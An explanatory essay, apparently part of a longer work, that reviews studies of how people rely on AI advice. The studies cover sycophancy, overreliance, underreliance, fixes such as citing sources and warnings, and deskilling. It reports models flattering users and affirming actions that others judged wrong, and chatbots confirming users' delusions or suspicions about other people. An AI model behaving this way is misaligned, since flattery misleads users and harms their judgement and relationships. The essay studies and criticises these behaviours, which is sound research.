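*Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them excessively. One form is agreeing with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a broader form they call *social sycophancy*, which is affirming the user's actions, outlook or self-image. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user's words but still flatters them.

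The researchers suspect that training contributes to this, because developers adjust models to please users in the short term and people like being told they are right. In one example from the study, quoted by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that people are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the person's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that the lack of bins was unfortunate.

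Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the action far more often than people, who did so 39% of the time. These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such a reply to about 885 of the requests and took no clear side on the rest.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, choosing only cases in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases, about the rate expected from a coin toss. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the models had to give only a verdict. To tell leniency from poor judgement, readers would also need to know how often the models blamed posters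 whom the community had cleared. The comparison with human advice is better evidence of a bias in the user's favour. The tests took place between March and August 2025, according to the preprint, and newer models may behave differently.

A biased adviser can still be informative when its verdict goes against its bias. Suppose the woman thinks it equally likely that she was right or wrong to cancel, and the chatbot clears 90% of people who were in the right and 51% of those who were in the wrong. If it clears her, the chance that she was right rises only from 50% to about 64%. If it blames her, the chance falls to about 17%. The 90% is invented, and "right" means only that the Reddit community would have sided with her, but the example shows why she should take criticism from a flattering source more seriously than praise.

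She can also test for the bias by starting a new conversation and describing the quarrel as her brother would. If the chatbot favours whoever is telling the story both times, she can't learn from its verdict who was right.

### Effects on certainty and apologies

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict in which the Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table compares the ratings of those who got sycophantic replies with those who got critical ones.

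| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how friendly the reply was | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. A warmer tone didn't significantly change how replies affected participants' judgements. Participants rated a reply lower when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but this belief didn't significantly change the reply's effect on their judgements either, so a "generated by AI" label probably wouldn't protect them.

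The experiment with real conflicts is closest to the woman's situation, but it can't show that sycophancy made people's judgements worse. According to the preprint, the researchers told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever had happened. Some people who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may have come from the critical one making people feel guilty. The imagined conflicts give better evidence of harm because the sycophantic reply moved people away from a widely shared judgement, though the participants had no real relationship at risk.

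Despite these limits, the experiments show that a single short conversation can change how people see a quarrel, in whichever direction the chatbot leans. People also rated the flattering chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain part of the effect. If so, asking the chatbot about the other person's side would help more than asking it to be honest.

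### What 1.5 million conversations show

Experiments can't measure how often advice goes wrong in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers came from the University of Toronto, the ACS Research Group and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Deference alone doesn't count, so a patient who follows her doctor's advice is not disempowered if the advice serves what she cares about.

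A transcript rarely reveals a person's true values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. AI models sorted the conversations and rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates of severe potential in the table are from Anthropic's summary, and the last column is based on the paper.

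| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | User trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | User hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

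One conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, and one in 6,000 had severe potential to distort a user's actions. Futurism mistakenly reported these figures as the rates at which conversations "led to" distortion. Signs that distortion had occurred included a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the chatbot had drafted. Signs of distorted actions were slightly more common than severe potential for them because the researchers also looked for these signs in conversations with moderate potential.

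The true rates could be higher or lower. Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably too low, because they saw each conversation in isolation and a user who regrets a message may never return to mention it. The counts of severe potential are also uncertain. More than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of a human's, but an error of one level matters when severe cases are rare. Anthropic's summary puts moderate potential for distorted beliefs at about 1 in 245. If the AI had wrongly rated a tenth of the truly moderate cases as severe, they would make up more than half of the severe count. Rating severe cases as moderate would make that count too low.

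The overall rates also understate the risk for someone asking about her brother, because they include many conversations about programming. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The 8% includes conversations in which someone regularly asked the chatbot what to do and may have been content with the result, so it doesn't mean that the advice harmed one person in 12.

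In the conversations that raised concern, users had usually asked for the advice they got, such as whether a partner was manipulative or what to write to him, and they accepted it with little resistance. The chatbot most commonly distorted users' beliefs by confirming what they already suspected, often about what another person was thinking or feeling. Some users sent the chatbot's messages word for word and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This is close to Hills's worry, because the sender had the words of an apology or a break-up without the judgement behind them.

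The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had acted against her own values, but above average when there were signs that she had adopted a false belief. People who rate conversations may differ from other users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more challenging reply. But a person who believes something false doesn't know it's false, so her satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice was good. If the chatbot assures the woman that her brother is being unreasonable, she may be pleased with the answer until she hears his side.

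## Do people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, and what helps them?

When a question has a known answer, researchers can give people some correct answers and some wrong ones, and count how many of each they accept. Users' satisfaction is a poor measure of whether they were right to accept an answer.

### Puzzles with planted answers

The preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used this method in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

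Each puzzle had a chat window beside it where participants could question GPT-4o as much as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people could use a chatbot to solve puzzles and 121 could not. Those with a chatbot asked it about slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0% when its planted answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They also rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, 11.7 points higher than people without a chatbot.

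Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt a system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps directing and assessing the work. When the system gave a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender and replacing it with the right answer as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73.2% of these cases counted as surrender and 19.7% as offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the wrong answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

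These labels depend on the result, so they don't show how hard anyone thought. The planted wrong answer was also the one many people would have given anyway. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that counting agreement can't separate people who relied on a system from people who already shared its view.

When the planted answer was wrong, having a chatbot lowered the share of puzzles solved by 14.3 percentage points compared with having none, but people asked it about only 52.8% of those puzzles. Assuming the chatbot had no effect on puzzles people didn't ask about, its wrong advice made them miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved in roughly 27% of the cases in which they asked (14.3 / 0.528). By the same reasoning, its correct advice helped them solve a puzzle they would otherwise have missed in roughly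 46% of cases (25.2 / 0.544). Wrong advice did harm, but much less than one might infer from the 79.8% figure.

### Were they irrational to follow it?

The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and people still did better with it than without it. They solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, (71.0 + 31.5) / 2, compared with 45.8% for people on their own. If they behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right a fraction *s* of the time, the percentage they solved would be

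31.5 + 39.5 × s

This equals 45.8 when *s* is about 0.36, so a chatbot that was right more than about 36% of the time would have helped them on average.

It is hard to call the participants irrational just for following the chatbot. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", because deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. The participants had no particular reason to suspect that half of the answers were wrong, and a mistake on a puzzle had little consequence for them, so they had little reason to check.

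But these puzzles are very easy to check. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20, which is too much. Participants also overestimated their accuracy. If we read their confidence ratings as percentages, people without a chatbot did so by about 20 points and people with one by about 26. Confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. Overconfidence would be a more serious problem outside the laboratory, because people who feel sure of an answer see no reason to check it with someone like a pharmacist.

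The chatbot was more useful to people in a hurry. In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without help, participants solved 32.6% of the puzzles with this limit and 46.9% without it. People who used the chatbot at least twice solved about 42% with the limit and about 50% without it, so their advantage over unaided work was about 9 points with the limit and 3 points without it. Some of this advantage could reflect differences between people who choose to use a chatbot and people who don't.

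### The vanishing "I don't know"

Participants in those experiments had to choose an answer, but in ordinary life people can say they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The experiments used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let people decline to answer.

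In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult a model declined only 6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers from the same model, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared on the screen automatically. When no money was at stake, people who saw the answer declined 1% of the questions, while those who didn't see it declined 35%.

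The researchers chose these questions because their model, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time. Newer models often got all but the hardest one right. The experiments therefore show what people do when AI is wrong, not how often it misleads them. When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9.2% correctly.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who stopped saying "I don't know" can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who can't remember a turtle's colour has a reason to accept an answer from a source she has usually found reliable. The fall in correct answers is stronger evidence of a mistake, because some people must have given up answers they would have got right on their own.

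Accounts of the effect on confidence differ. The paper's abstract describes confidence as nearly doubling, while IBM quotes Capraro as saying that it rose "by a factor of 2.5". Both descriptions fit the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence:

| Money at stake? | Confidence without AI | Confidence with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 29.6 | 75.9 | 2.6 |
| Yes | 37.7 | 73.5 | 1.9 |

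IBM's article also presents the 27.5% and 9.2% accuracy figures as covering all the conditions, but they come only from the conditions without money at stake.

The questions people declined to answer can't explain much of the difference, even if very low confidence ratings on them lowered the average for the group without AI. In the condition without stakes, people without AI declined 17% of the questions. Even if they had rated their confidence at zero on all of those, their average for the other questions would have been only about 36.

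When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and kept what they had if they declined to answer. Answering therefore paid only when the chance of being right was above 50%. People with AI had an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense given what they believed. But they were right on only 17% of the questions and wrong on about 81%, and lost about 6 cents a question. People without AI lost a little over 1 cent a question, so they too should probably have declined more often.

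The payments made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the model on an average of 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and the share they answered correctly rose from 10% to 17%. In the third experiment, which reminded them of the payments before every question, the share of questions they declined rose from 2% to 8%. People without AI declined 41% under the same conditions.

### Medical questions from the public

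An experiment by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, is closer to a question about ibuprofen than puzzles and film trivia are. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes it in a review of research on how people detect AI errors. The 1,298 participants worked through medical scenarios using either an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or their usual resources. They had to identify relevant conditions and choose what to do next, such as seeing a doctor.

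On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, which was no better than people who used their usual resources.

Overreliance can't easily explain this result, since people who copied answers that were right 94.9% of the time would have done far better. Blanchard and colleagues attribute the gap to a breakdown in the interaction between people and models. People may have left out important symptoms, which would have made the question different and harder for the model. Or they may have received the right suggestion and not used it, which would be underreliance. The overall scores don't show how much each contributed.

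A model's score on complete descriptions of patients is a poor estimate of how often it will help members of the public. For a woman who takes a blood thinner, the most relevant test of a chatbot's reliability is one in which people like her ask the questions. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but researchers would need to test them with patients to find out.

### Rejecting good advice

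To find out whether advice changed anyone's mind, researchers can make people answer before they see it. They then count how often people switch to the advice. For numerical estimates, they can calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 600 sweets, is advised that it holds 800, and settles on 700, they have moved halfway towards the advice and so given it a weight of 0.5. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, even when moving halfway would have been more accurate.

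Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used this design with 400 people and GPT-4o advice selected to be correct about half the time. On difficult questions from a law school admission test, participants were right 36.0% of the time before reading the advice and 46.1% after. They would have scored about 50% by always copying the advice, and 62.1% by choosing correctly whenever either they or the model had the right answer. They lost points both by accepting wrong advice and by rejecting correct advice.

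People also rely too little on AI when they don't ask it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a chatbot got 29% of the puzzles wrong even when the correct answer was available in the chat window. With the same habits and a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would have solved about 67% of the puzzles, while someone who always asked it and copied its answer would have solved 90%. People with these habits miss more correct answers as systems become more accurate, although they may reasonably prefer to solve a puzzle themselves.

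Some underreliance may come from *algorithm aversion*, a term Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced in 2015 for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Other researchers have found *algorithm appreciation*, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's. Both can occur if people start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it fail. People often miss a chatbot's mistakes because its wrong answers look much like its correct ones. A user may therefore trust a chatbot too much on medicines, where she can't spot its mistakes, and too little on other subjects after seeing one absurd answer.

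Researchers find reliance harder to measure in longer conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a user may accept one sentence of a reply and reject the next, and that a chatbot can influence the user gradually over many exchanges. They suggest comparing users' drafts with their final texts, recording whether they open sources, and checking the outcome days or weeks later. They also suggest treating reliance that leads to a bad outcome as overreliance, but this has the usual weakness of judging reliance by its results.

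### Explanations and sources

A remedy that only makes people accept fewer answers reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. To judge a remedy, we therefore need to know how it affects people's acceptance of both correct and wrong answers.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources on 308 people. It used factual questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each participant saw four correct answers and four wrong ones. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

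The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the system, and how often they would be right overall if the system were right half the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time. The last column assumes their behaviour stays the same.

| What came with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Right overall, 50% system | Right overall, 90% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
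| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People rejected almost a third of the correct answers that came with nothing else, which is more evidence of underreliance. The share of wrong answers they accepted was even larger, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to guess wrong.

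Explanations made people accept more correct answers and more wrong ones, so they reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. Sources made people accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. The increase for correct answers could be due to chance, but the difference between the effects on correct and wrong answers was statistically significant. Of these remedies, sources therefore have the strongest evidence for reducing overreliance without causing underreliance.

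Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how accurate the system is. Sources alone gave the best results when the system was right half the time. On these figures, adding an explanation is worthwhile once the system is right more than about 57% of the time, because people then accept more extra correct answers than extra wrong ones. In a medical chatbot, the extra wrong answers might still do more harm than the extra correct ones do good.

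Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the system was wrong, even people who opened a source reached the correct answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who open sources may be more careful in other ways, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The researchers had checked that the sources were real and relevant, which users can't assume about the links in an ordinary chatbot's reply.

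In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One gave "yes" as the answer to the question about Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share only about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This suggests that pointing out contradictions could reduce overreliance, but the result rests on only three questions. None of the correct answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would also make people reject a correct answer.

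### Clarifying questions

A good pharmacist would ask the woman what other medicines she takes before recommending a painkiller, and chatbots increasingly ask such questions too. The answers can make the chatbot's advice more accurate, but they can also make users less careful with it.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half answered two questions about their preferences before getting a recommendation, and the other half got one straight away. Each person saw one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. For example, someone who needed a lock installed within a week might get a plan that took two weeks.

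| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The questions made people more willing to accept recommendations, but not much better at telling good ones from bad ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad recommendations was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them. Zheng and colleagues don't call this overreliance or underreliance, because people could ask for a change simply to suit their tastes. Some of the extra acceptance was probably sensible, since the recommendations took people's answers into account.

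Mistakes were harder to catch when they concerned something the chatbot had asked about. People accepted 60% of recommendations with such a mistake, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. If a chatbot asks whether someone would rather install the lock himself and then follows his answer, he may assume it also got the installation date right. The same could happen with medicines, where a chatbot may ask the woman whether she prefers tablets or a gel and follow her answer without considering her blood thinner.

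### Warnings and stated uncertainty

After the experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained each mistake to the participants and asked whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the mistake had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected something was wrong and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. People may misremember what they noticed, but the difference is very large. Suspicion seems to help little unless it leads someone to find the mistake.

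This may be why general warnings are so weak. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and note that most studies measure only reliance. In one trial they review, a warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, a warning about AI as a source made people trust AI less in general but didn't reduce the influence of particular false claims.

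Bo and colleagues got a somewhat better result by adding a reminder to every reply to verify the information and adapt it to the problem. They divided people's rate of switching to good advice by their rate of switching to bad advice. On the law school questions, the reminder was the only one of three changes that significantly improved this ratio. It didn't significantly improve people's scores, however, and the researchers suspect that people would learn to ignore it.

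The ratio can also be misleading. Someone who follows 60% of good advice and 40% of bad advice has a ratio of 1.5. So does someone who follows 3% of good advice and 2% of bad advice, even though they reject nearly all the good advice they get.

The other two changes were to highlight words the model had given a low probability, and to hint at the answer without stating it. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary, all three changes reduced overreliance in at least some cases but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate. For highlighting, one reason may be that a model's uncertainty about its next word is often about how to phrase something.

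Stated uncertainty should help more when it is higher for answers that are more likely to be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which the wording of a model's explanations matched its internal confidence. The matched wording narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy, and made people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues also cite work by Cabrera and colleagues in which describing where a system tended to fail helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. The woman would probably learn more from a note that a chatbot often misses interactions between three or more drugs than from a reminder that it can be wrong.

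### Thinking first, pay and feedback

Designers can also make people think before they see a system's answer, for example by asking them to commit to their own answer first. Blanchard and colleagues include an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that tried such methods on nutrition decisions. Zheng and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that encouraging people to think can reduce overreliance, although people tend to like these methods less. Besides whether people accept fewer wrong answers, we need to know whether they still accept correct ones, since people who have committed to an answer may cling to it when the system is right.

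Answering a question before seeing the AI's advice is not enough by itself to keep people from misjudging that advice. Bo and colleagues made every participant answer first, and people still accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice. Because no group saw the advice without answering first, the experiment can't show whether answering first helped.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, pay and immediate feedback helped people reject a chatbot's wrong answers and accept its correct ones. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately whether each answer was right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers and followed 92.2% of its correct ones, compared with 20.0% and 87.6% for people without pay or feedback. This counts against the idea that seeing a chatbot fail always makes people reject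 its good advice, though the figures cover only the puzzles on which people still chose to ask.

Pay and feedback always came together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. They may also have improved people's puzzle-solving more than their judgment of the chatbot. Without AI, people with pay and feedback solved 64.2% of the puzzles, compared with 42.4% for the others. With the chatbot, they solved 63.3%, so it no longer helped them on average. For these people, a chatbot had to be right about 53% of the time to break even, well above the 36% in the first experiment. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

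People ordinarily don't find out straight away whether a chatbot's answer was right, but they can sometimes check for themselves. The woman could ask the chatbot ten questions about medicines whose leaflets she has at home. Before checking each answer against the leaflet, she would write down whether she believed it. Ten questions are too few to measure the chatbot's accuracy precisely, but she could see whether the answers she doubted were the wrong ones.

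## Does regular reliance weaken a person's own judgement?

The woman taking a blood thinner never knew much pharmacology, so she can't lose that skill by asking a chatbot about painkillers. But if her pharmacist uses a chatbot to look up every drug interaction, he may get out of practice at working them out himself, and eventually at noticing when the chatbot is wrong. Researchers call this kind of loss *deskilling*.

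People who worry about deskilling often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- *Less effort*: people think less while an AI system is helping them. To test this, researchers have to compare people's effort on the same task with and without help.
- *Worse unaided performance*: people who have had help do worse later without it. This needs a comparison group that practised without help, and a later test without AI, preferably after days or weeks.
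- *Weaker checking*: people get worse at telling the system's right answers from its wrong ones. This needs a delayed test on new answers, some of them wrong.

Someone who relies on software for a task may think less about it, get worse at it, or get worse at noticing errors, and any of these can happen without the others. A pharmacist who lets software calculate doses thinks less about arithmetic, but may be just as good at it a year later. Another may become slow at arithmetic but still notice at once when a dose is ten times too high.

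### Effort during the task

People seem to think less when a chatbot helps them. Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned students to write an argument with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it scored significantly lower on a questionnaire about their effort, attention and depth of thought. In a survey by Lee and colleagues, described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), knowledge workers who often used generative AI reported less mental effort and a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". Both results rely on people's own reports of their thinking.

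In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) used scalp sensors to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. A third used ChatGPT, a third a search engine and a third no tools. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT group generally showed the weakest links between signals from different parts of the scalp, a measure called *connectivity*. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and remembered them worst. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and people who had written without tools used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users' connectivity still didn't fully match that of people who had worked without tools, which Kosmyna and colleagues took as a sign of "cognitive debt".

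This is weak evidence of a lasting effect. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study like this needs about 159 participants. They also criticise the preprint for not explaining clearly how it corrected for up to 1,000 statistical tests, and for contradicting itself about which group quoted its essays better after the switch. Connectivity may also be lower because people change strategy or feel less motivated. The search-engine group quoted its essays about as well as the group without tools, so the ChatGPT group's poor memory may come more from not having written the sentences than from using a tool.

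Saving effort is one of the main reasons to use a tool, so it isn't harmful in itself. It becomes a problem if people later have to do the work themselves and can't.

### Working without the chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people tried to solve 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 and could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%.

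The researchers' exclusion rules may have exaggerated this gap. They left out people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, probably because people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test given beforehand, and the gap shrank. People who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others, and the difference in how many problems the two groups skipped could be due to chance.

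How people used the AI seemed to matter. Most said they had used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been more interested in learning, even though the groups scored similarly on the first test.

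The final problems came within about 15 minutes, too soon for people to have forgotten how to do fractions. Those who copied answers had probably missed useful practice, or had got used to quick answers and didn't feel like making an effort when their reward didn't depend on their score. The experiments are good evidence that copying answers is a poor way to practise, but weaker evidence that it causes a lasting loss of ability.

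*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 students at the end of a session and again 48 hours later. On one task, students without AI worked for an average of 11.4 minutes and those with AI for 5.9. In a quiz on what they had just done, students without AI scored an average of 0.53 and those with AI 0.41. The gap was the same two days later, so students who used AI had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. Twelve of the 29 students who used AI couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 who worked without it. These results show how well the students knew the programs they had submitted, but don't show how well they would write new ones.

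*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined maths coursework from before and after generative AI became widely available. Students began to spend less time on problems that AI can easily solve, but only when unsupervised. In later supervised tests without AI, they remembered less of the material. The study didn't record who had used a chatbot, so some other change over the same years may explain the results. But any other explanation would also have to account for why students sped up only when unsupervised.

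Randomised studies also suggest that students learn less when a chatbot does their exercises. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practised maths with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to guide students through the work partly prevented this. Liu and colleagues also cite research by Barcaui that found lasting harm to undergraduates' performance after AI-assisted coursework. But these students were still learning, so the results are weak evidence of how reliance affects a pharmacist who has practised for 20 years.

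### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors in Poland who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, their four centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system isn't generative AI and doesn't give written advice.

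The centres switched the system on for some days and off for others. In the three months before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians' unaided performance declined after they had used AI.

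The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, less often than they had without AI a few months before. We would expect this if the later patients had fewer adenomas, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment.

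The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started high, but Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

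| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. This is some evidence against lasting deskilling but doesn't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%. On average, the inexperienced doctors reached the last phase about two years after they started, so improvement from ordinary practice may have hidden a loss of skill.

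The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, perhaps because they had got used to the system finding growths for them. Patients examined on a day without AI would still be worse off, but a hospital could deal with inattention more easily than with doctors who no longer recognise an adenoma.

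### The extended mind

Losing a skill isn't always bad. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. People who write things down probably learn less by heart, but they can use far more information. Many people who use calculators have become slow at long division, and it hardly matters.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that some tools are literally part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for others. Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that a tool can contribute to thinking without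 being part of the mind.

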